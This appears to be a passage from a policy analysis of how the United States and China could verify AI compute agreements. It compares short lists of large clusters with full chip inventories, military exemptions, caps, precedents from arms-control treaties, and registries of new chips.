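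An exempt stock can also start small and grow quickly. About a week of Huawei's estimated 2026 output would supply the 17,000 H100e that could repeat Grok 4's training under more favourable assumptions. The armed forces could take these chips straight from the factory, or a civilian developer could place its cluster under military authority by contract, without moving any chips.

An exemption also gives the government an excuse for any discrepancy. If inspectors cannot find 50,000 chips on the register, it can say that the army has them. If satellite images reveal a 150 MW data centre that is missing from the short list, it can say the same. Inspectors could not show that either declaration was incomplete.

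For now, exempting China's military compute might hide little frontier training. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial companies, rather than the government, develop China's most capable models, and PLA units ask suppliers for systems that use these models. But those companies currently face no limits on training, and military contracts would become much more attractive to them if an agreement restricted civilian clusters. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because doing so would make verification much harder.

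### Capping the exempt chips

A cap limits the damage if it satisfies this condition:

exempt chips + undetected civilian chips < chips needed for a forbidden run

If the forbidden run takes 17,000 H100e and the civilian declaration could be missing 10,000, the cap on military and classified compute has to be below 7,000. It must apply to the whole country, or the army, navy and air force could each hold 7,000. If the agreement forbids a fixed level of capability, the cap also has to fall over time. After two years of threefold annual progress in algorithms, a run reaching the same capability would take only about 1,900 H100e. The 10,000 H100e that could be missing from the civilian declaration would then be enough for the run, whatever the cap on military and classified compute.

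A cap set as a percentage of each country's stock would be too generous and unequal. At 5%, China could exempt 130,000 of its 2.6 million H100e. If the United States had, say, 15 million, it could exempt 750,000, enough for four clusters that could each train Grok 4 in 90 days.

An equal cap of 7,000 would require the United States to declare El Capitan. Washington might accept declaring only the machine's size, since the number of accelerators is already public and only the calculations are secret. It might be less willing to let Chinese inspectors count the accelerators.

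The cap is difficult to check because inspectors cannot see the exempt chips. They could subtract the civilian chips from the national total, but they would need a complete civilian inventory. A short list with a capped exemption would therefore require most of the work that the short list was meant to avoid. Even with that inventory, a 1% error in a stock of 2.6 million H100e would be 26,000 H100e, nearly four times the cap.

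Inspectors could instead record each new chip at the factory as civilian or exempt, and stop tracking it once it entered the exempt stock. This would give a running total without revealing where the military uses its chips. It would not cover chips the military already had.

With a short list, the parties could cap the size of each exempt site and use satellite images to find any above the cap. The armed forces could still have many medium-sized sites. Power supply may also be a weaker clue at military sites. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A cluster of 17,000 H100s needs about 20 MW before cooling.

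### Classified data centres without AI chips

Military secrecy is one of Scher and Thiergart's reasons for tracking chips rather than buildings. Governments would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into data centres that run classified networks, even those with no AI chips. Inspectors who got in would spend their time checking whether the sites had AI chips and what the chips were used for.

Counting chips is less intrusive for classified data centres that receive no accelerators, because they never appear in the records if the count begins at the factory. But chips already in use have no such records, and a classified building would be a good place to hide some. To confirm that an inventory is complete, inspectors may sometimes have to look inside a building that supposedly has no accelerators.

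An inventory is more intrusive than a register of buildings for a military site that has accelerators. An adversary can estimate roughly what the site can compute from the number and model of its chips, and can use serial numbers to trace its suppliers. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s wanted them for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. A complete inventory would have to include this laboratory and its address, even though 16 chips are far too few for frontier training.

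A list of clusters above 100,000 H100e would leave out that laboratory, El Capitan, and any classified network without a cluster that large. The argument about classified sites is therefore a good reason to count chips instead of buildings, but also a reason to prefer the short list to a complete inventory.

### What existing treaties allow

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries from building nuclear weapons but lets them use uranium for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement with these countries suspends inspections of material used in non-peaceful activities. The country must first inform the agency, promise not to use the material in weapons, and agree on when inspections will stop. While inspections are suspended, the country reports the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but the agency learns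 nothing classified about the activity. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

The safeguards clause that exempts uranium for submarine reactors is close to declaring a cluster's size without its use. But the exempt uranium comes out of an inventory that is supposed to cover all the country's nuclear material, while a list of the largest clusters doesn't give the country's total compute. Uranium also stays in a submarine's reactor for years, whereas a cluster can switch from simulation to training as soon as someone starts a new job. No country had used the clause when Australia and Brazil began talks with the IAEA about nuclear-powered submarines. The clause also doesn't bind the United States or China, which as recognised nuclear powers have voluntary agreements that let them keep military facilities out of safeguards altogether.

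The Chemical Weapons Convention has no military exemption. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country, and the host must provide "managed access". The host may remove documents, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical tests to checking for listed chemicals, and restrict inspectors to a random selection of buildings. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

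Managed access would suit a chip count, because inspectors can count accelerators in a computer that is switched off. However, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can delay access for up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country. Unlike chemicals, which may leave traces, chips leave none when removed, so inspectors would have to watch every exit during the delay. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds.

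New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, came closest to counting secret military equipment directly. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. The two sides exchanged data every six months and gave each missile and bomber a unique identifier. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

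New START shows that rivals can count each other's weapons without learning how they work or where they are aimed, but China was never a party and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty also left out warheads in storage, much as a list of large clusters leaves out scattered chips. Each side could accept that because loading stored warheads onto missiles takes time, and missile silos and submarines have few civilian uses. Chips in storage also take time to install and connect, but a civilian cluster can be used for military work immediately.

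A cap might benefit from a rule like New START's, which counted each heavy bomber as one warhead because this was easy to check, although a bomber can carry many more. A chip agreement could count each closed military site by its power supply. At 0.85 kW per H100e, the ratio for newer Nvidia chips, a site with 20 MW of IT power would count as about 23,500 H100e whatever was inside. This would penalise classified data centres with no AI chips, but a government could avoid the penalty by letting inspectors confirm that there were none.

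### Limiting use without revealing it

Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips could make it safer to let China declare the size of its military compute without declaring its use. In their example, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, a group of 128 H100s has to exchange about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction to take part in ordinary training, but only about 85 kilobytes a second to run the finished model for users. A limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second would therefore allow the group to run the model but make ordinary training impractical. That limit is about a hundredth of the upload speed used by participants in the Covenant-72B training run.

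Inspectors could verify a limit on the speed of connections between chips at a military site by checking the cables and switches, without seeing any software or data. They would still have to enter the building, and they would need cameras or frequent visits to make sure nobody added a faster link. The limit would suit armed forces that only run finished models, but not Lawrence Livermore, because large simulations, like AI training, need fast connections between thousands of chips.

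### The Trump-Xi understanding on military AI

The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 concerns how armed forces use AI, and it came with no published way to check compliance. Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

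Neither kind of compute declaration would provide the missing check in either country. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that verification could cover, but their methods are for thousands of chips working for months. A system that recommends targets might run on a single server. A complete inventory would list that server but could not show whether an officer had approved a strike. Even a record of approval might not prove much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

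## Which agreements need which standard

Whether China should list its largest clusters or every accelerator depends on what the agreement is for. The table compares four rules that governments might adopt.

| Rule | What the verifier must know | What a cheater gains | Declaration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of frontier training runs | Which clusters can do them, and when a run starts | A few months of secrecy | Largest clusters |
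| Cap on the size of a run | That no group of chips exceeds the cap | A model its rival may not train | Largest clusters for a high cap, almost every chip for a low one |
| Cap on national compute | The total number of chips | More compute than its rival | Complete inventory |
| Limits on large-scale deployment | What the chips are running | More AI labour than its rival | Complete inventory and records of use, but neither for public services |

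### Notice of frontier training runs

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines an agreement in which the United States and China warn each other before any training run above a set size. Both may keep building larger models, but an undeclared run above that size is illegal. Daley thinks this could appeal to both countries if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A country that expected to win outright from a short lead would have little reason to warn its rival.

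The rule allows every run that a developer declares, so a cheater gains only secrecy. Most frontier runs would probably happen openly at known sites, where a verifier could compare the notices with power use and job records. A list of the largest clusters is enough for that comparison.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar system in which cloud companies provide chips only after checking that the developer has given notice. This would work for rented clusters, including those abroad, but a company that trains on its own chips has no outside provider to check it.

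Here, inspectors would need frequent data from a few sites more than a complete inventory. A 90-day training run could start and finish between two quarterly declarations, and Daley points out that finding a run after the model has been trained and copied gives no warning.

### A cap on the size of training runs

A cap on the size of runs gives a cheater a stronger motive, because the hidden run produces a model the other side has agreed not to build. The size of the cap determines how many chips a verifier has to worry about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would ban runs above a stated size. The MIRI draft sets the limit at 10^24 operations, another proposal sets it at 10^25, and two set it at 10^27.

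The next table shows how many H100s a developer willing to train for 11 months would need to reach each limit, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed. The last column assumes no loss from splitting the run.

| Limit on a run | H100s needed | H100s per site, if split across ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 35,000 | 3,500 |
| 10^26 operations | 3,500 | 350 |
| 10^25 operations | 350 | 35 |
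| 10^24 operations | 35 | 4 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100e (about 10 MW) or more if nobody tries to hide them. They think someone could still hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Their 10 MW figure comes from one test of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The Federation of American Scientists' figure of 50 to 100 MW is a safer guide for China, because searching a whole country is harder than classifying a sample.

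On the more optimistic figure, a list of large clusters could support a limit of 10^27 but none of the lower limits, and only if the cheater used a single site. Splitting the run across ten sites would defeat it. If the limit fell threefold a year to keep up with better algorithms, a single-site violation would need fewer than 10,000 H100s after about 14 months.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can train across scattered sites with little loss, so their scheme has to cover small data centres too. They conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious work. Much of that work is on hardware that checks what chips are doing, which neither kind of declaration can show.

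### A cap on national compute

A cap on a country's total compute requires a complete inventory by definition. To check a declared total, inspectors also need the addresses of the sites where the compute is located.

The purpose of the cap determines how accurate the inventory must be. If the aim is to keep two countries' compute roughly level, hiding 150,000 H100e above a cap of 3 million might hardly matter. It would matter a great deal if the aim is to prevent training runs the size of Grok 4's.

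Governments could cap the production of new chips instead, as two of the eight proposals do. Inspectors would then count chips at the factories and would not need to count existing ones. This would slow the growth of each country's stock, but it would preserve whatever lead one country already had.

### Limits on large-scale deployment

Deployment means using a finished model, whether to answer questions from the public or to do research inside a company. An agreement might limit how many copies of a powerful model can run at once. Scher and colleagues note that limits on training are no longer enough once a dangerous model exists.

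Running a model is much easier to spread across many sites than training one. Chips in different cities can each run their own copy without exchanging any data, so a cheater could use 1,000 sites with 100 H100e each and lose almost no efficiency. A list of large clusters would miss all of these sites. A complete inventory would show where the chips were, but a verifier would still need records of what they ran.

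Public services are an exception, because a foreign official can see that they exist and test them. China already regulates them. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the main question under Chinese rules is whether a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If it does, regulators know which company to hold responsible. Zhao adds that this approach is weaker when developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download. It also does little about a laboratory that runs thousands of AI agents for its own research.

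### The cost in sites and secrets

A lower threshold covers many more data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100e. The estimate includes data centres of every kind and probably misses many in China. A 0.1 MW data centre fits in a 12-metre container and has cooling equipment like that on ordinary shops and offices.

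If one team inspects a site a week, it can visit China's 52 clusters of 10,000 cards or more in about a year. Visiting the invented country's 2,043 sites above 16 H100e in the same time would take 41 teams. Random sampling would reduce the number of visits, but companies would still have to keep records for every site.

Companies would also have to reveal more. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) shows which kinds of disclosure Chinese experts object to. It criticises a draft American export rule, withdrawn in March 2026, that would have applied to buyers of American chips worldwide. Buyers of more than 1,000 top-end Nvidia chips would have had to disclose what their data centres were for, who leased them and the architecture of their models. American officials might also have inspected the servers and read their logs. The article calls this "one-way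 transparency" and says it would threaten the host country's sovereignty.

The Fudan University article was not about arms control. A treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would answer the complaint about one-way disclosure, but not the one about commercial secrets. A list of large clusters could leave out customers and model designs, while an inventory that names the holder of every chip would come much closer to revealing customers. The article also objects to tracking buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips, and only an inventory would include holders that small.

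Declared locations could become targets. The MIRI draft treaty allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware as a last resort if they have credible evidence of a forbidden project, and asks other members not to retaliate. A government that signed it would be telling its rival where to attack. The largest sites are already visible from space, so listing them adds little to the danger. Listing small sites adds more, because a government might count on them to survive an attack on the large ones.

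Capacity data can be sensitive even without addresses. Daley notes that chip inventories, network layouts and utilisation could show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks are. Better AI would help analysts learn more from the same records years later. Daley expects this to create a cycle in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, their domestic opponents demand stricter checks because uncertainty remains, and the stricter checks increase the fear of spying.

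### Equal duties on the United States

Under a shared threshold of 100,000 H100e, China might have to declare only one or two sites, while the United States would have to declare many more, including Colossus 2, which has roughly 1.2 million H100e. China would learn about more chips than it revealed, though much of the American information is already public. Washington knows less about China's smaller sites, so it would have more reason to ask for an inventory.

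The United States and China would both have to provide that inventory. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they do not think voluntary declarations would reassure either. They acknowledge that the treaty they propose would mean giving up the American lead in AI and risking leaks of sensitive information.

American officials have said little that would support such a treaty. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in prepared remarks on 10 November, said he wanted relations with China to rest on "balance and reciprocity", but he was describing talks on testing methods and incident alerts. VOA reports that Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A direct exchange of short lists would conflict less with that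 position than an international register would.

Chinese officials and experts have their own reasons to be wary of limits. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace frontier AI and for Washington to block chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Zhao reads this as an objection to Amodei's framing and doesn't think Beijing has taken a position on any particular way to slow development. He expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their effects on competition as well as their safety benefits.

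At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, wants mandatory reporting of incidents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. These views are more compatible with an agreement requiring notice of dangerous projects than with one capping national compute.

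Export controls make a complete inventory even harder for Beijing to accept, because the inventory would help Washington decide what to restrict next. On 4 December, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned Washington against building a "technological iron curtain", Gulf News reported in *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

### The 1963 test-ban talks

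In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language.

Science alone could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 3% chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and 7% with seven. Good intelligence would improve the odds, but someone would still have to decide what chance of missing a test was acceptable. Daley describes both three and seven as political judgements. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground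 tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology and on whether other countries noticed the digging. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Training across scattered sites could cause a similar dispute in talks about AI, since the loss of efficiency might be close to zero or large.

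Limiting an AI agreement to large clusters would resemble the 1963 decision if the rule itself also exempted small clusters. Both governments would then know that training on small clusters was legal. Banning a kind of training everywhere but requiring declarations only from large sites would be riskier, because the side that obeyed could be at a disadvantage without knowing it.

A ban that exempts small clusters would also achieve less than the partial nuclear test ban did. Moving nuclear tests underground greatly reduced the fallout even though testing continued, but a model trained at twenty small sites can do as much harm as one trained at a large site. A limit on large clusters would therefore help mainly by making dangerous training slower, more expensive or easier to notice. That may be enough for a notice agreement, but it's a much weaker basis for a ban on a fixed level of capability.

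### Full detail for large clusters and a total for the rest

A compromise could require full details of large clusters and only a national total for everything else. With a threshold of 10,000 H100e, the invented country would describe 23 sites holding 720,000 chips and report the other 280,000 by model, without addresses. The verifier could compare the grand total with factory and import records.

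Inspectors could not tell from the total whether the 280,000 chips were actually scattered, and that many chips would be enough for two hidden clusters of 100,000. Encrypted entries for the small sites would deal with this. When inspectors chose an entry to open, the country would have a few hours to show the chips at the stated address, too little time to move many of them.

Few checks would be needed. If 100,000 of the 280,000 chips were in a hidden cluster, six random checks would have a 93% chance of finding at least one chip missing from its stated address. If the hidden cluster held only 10,000 chips, 64 checks would give a 90% chance.

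This version protects most of the information in an inventory, but it saves little work because the country must still compile the whole list. Reporting only a rough total would take less work, but inspectors could not check it in this way. Either version also needs factory and import records to reveal chips that the country left out.

### All the chips of large controllers

Another compromise would make anyone who controls more than 10,000 H100e declare all their compute, including small sites and chips rented abroad. A company with twenty sites of 5,000 chips would have to list every site, and a developer leasing clusters in Malaysia would have to list those too. Universities, small companies and a buyer with 300 smuggled chips would have nothing to report.

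The list of controllers would be short. China's official total of 2.6 million H100e is enough for at most 260 controllers with 10,000 each, and the real number must be much lower because the biggest companies hold far more than that. The duty would also suit Chinese regulators, who are used to holding an identifiable company responsible.

The definition of control is the weak point. Two companies with 8,500 H100e each would be exempt, but together they could repeat Grok 4's training in 11 months. Adding up chips by ultimate parent company would catch subsidiaries of one group, but not two unrelated companies acting on government instructions. American negotiators might argue that Beijing can direct any Chinese company. If the treaty accepted that argument, the Chinese state would count as a single controller and have to declare nearly every chip in the country.

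Inspectors would also rely more on documents than on site visits. They could count the chips at each declared address, but they would need purchase orders, leases and cloud bills to find addresses a company had left out.

### A registry of new chips

The parties could instead leave existing chips uncounted and register every chip made or imported after a start date. People who already hold smuggled chips would not have to declare them, so the registry would need no amnesty. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking of new chips works, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

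They consider such tracking feasible, though in China it would require access to SMIC, Huawei's own factories and the plants that package the chips. A long gap between signing and the start date would encourage stockpiling, and six months of Huawei's output alone would add about 440,000 H100e of uncounted chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter even if fast production soon made them a small share of the total, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Whether they are right depends on the agreement's rule.

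The table assumes that 500,000 H100e remain uncounted in a national stock of 2.6 million, that 10% of the uncounted chips fail each year, and that China's total stock keeps growing by 146% a year. The last two columns show how many 90-day training runs the surviving uncounted chips could do at once. One column assumes that the largest runs start at Grok 4's size and grow fivefold a year. The other assumes that each year, a run reaching Grok 4's level needs a third as much compute as the year before.

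| Years after start | Old chips left (H100e) | Share of national stock | Runs at the current frontier | Runs reaching Grok 4's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 19% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 450,000 | 7% | 0.6 | 8 |
| 2 | 405,000 | 3% | 0.1 | 23 |
| 3 | 364,500 | 1% | 0.02 | 61 |

If a cap on national compute allows rapid growth, old chips soon become a small part of the total. They also quickly lose importance under a notice rule that covers only the largest current runs, because within a year they can no longer complete such a run in 90 days. Neither conclusion holds if the cap freezes the stock or the frontier stops growing.

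Under a ban on a fixed level of capability, the old chips become more useful every year. If a share *f* of them fails each year and better algorithms divide the compute needed by *a*, their usefulness grows whenever

(1 − *f*) × *a* > 1

With threefold annual progress, two-thirds of the old chips would have to fail every year to keep the danger constant. A registry of new chips would therefore need to start with a thorough search for old ones.

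Slower progress in algorithms would help, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research as well as chips. But even if progress stopped completely, the 500,000 old H100e would take about 11 years to fall below the 161,000 needed to repeat Grok 4's training in 90 days, if 10% failed each year.
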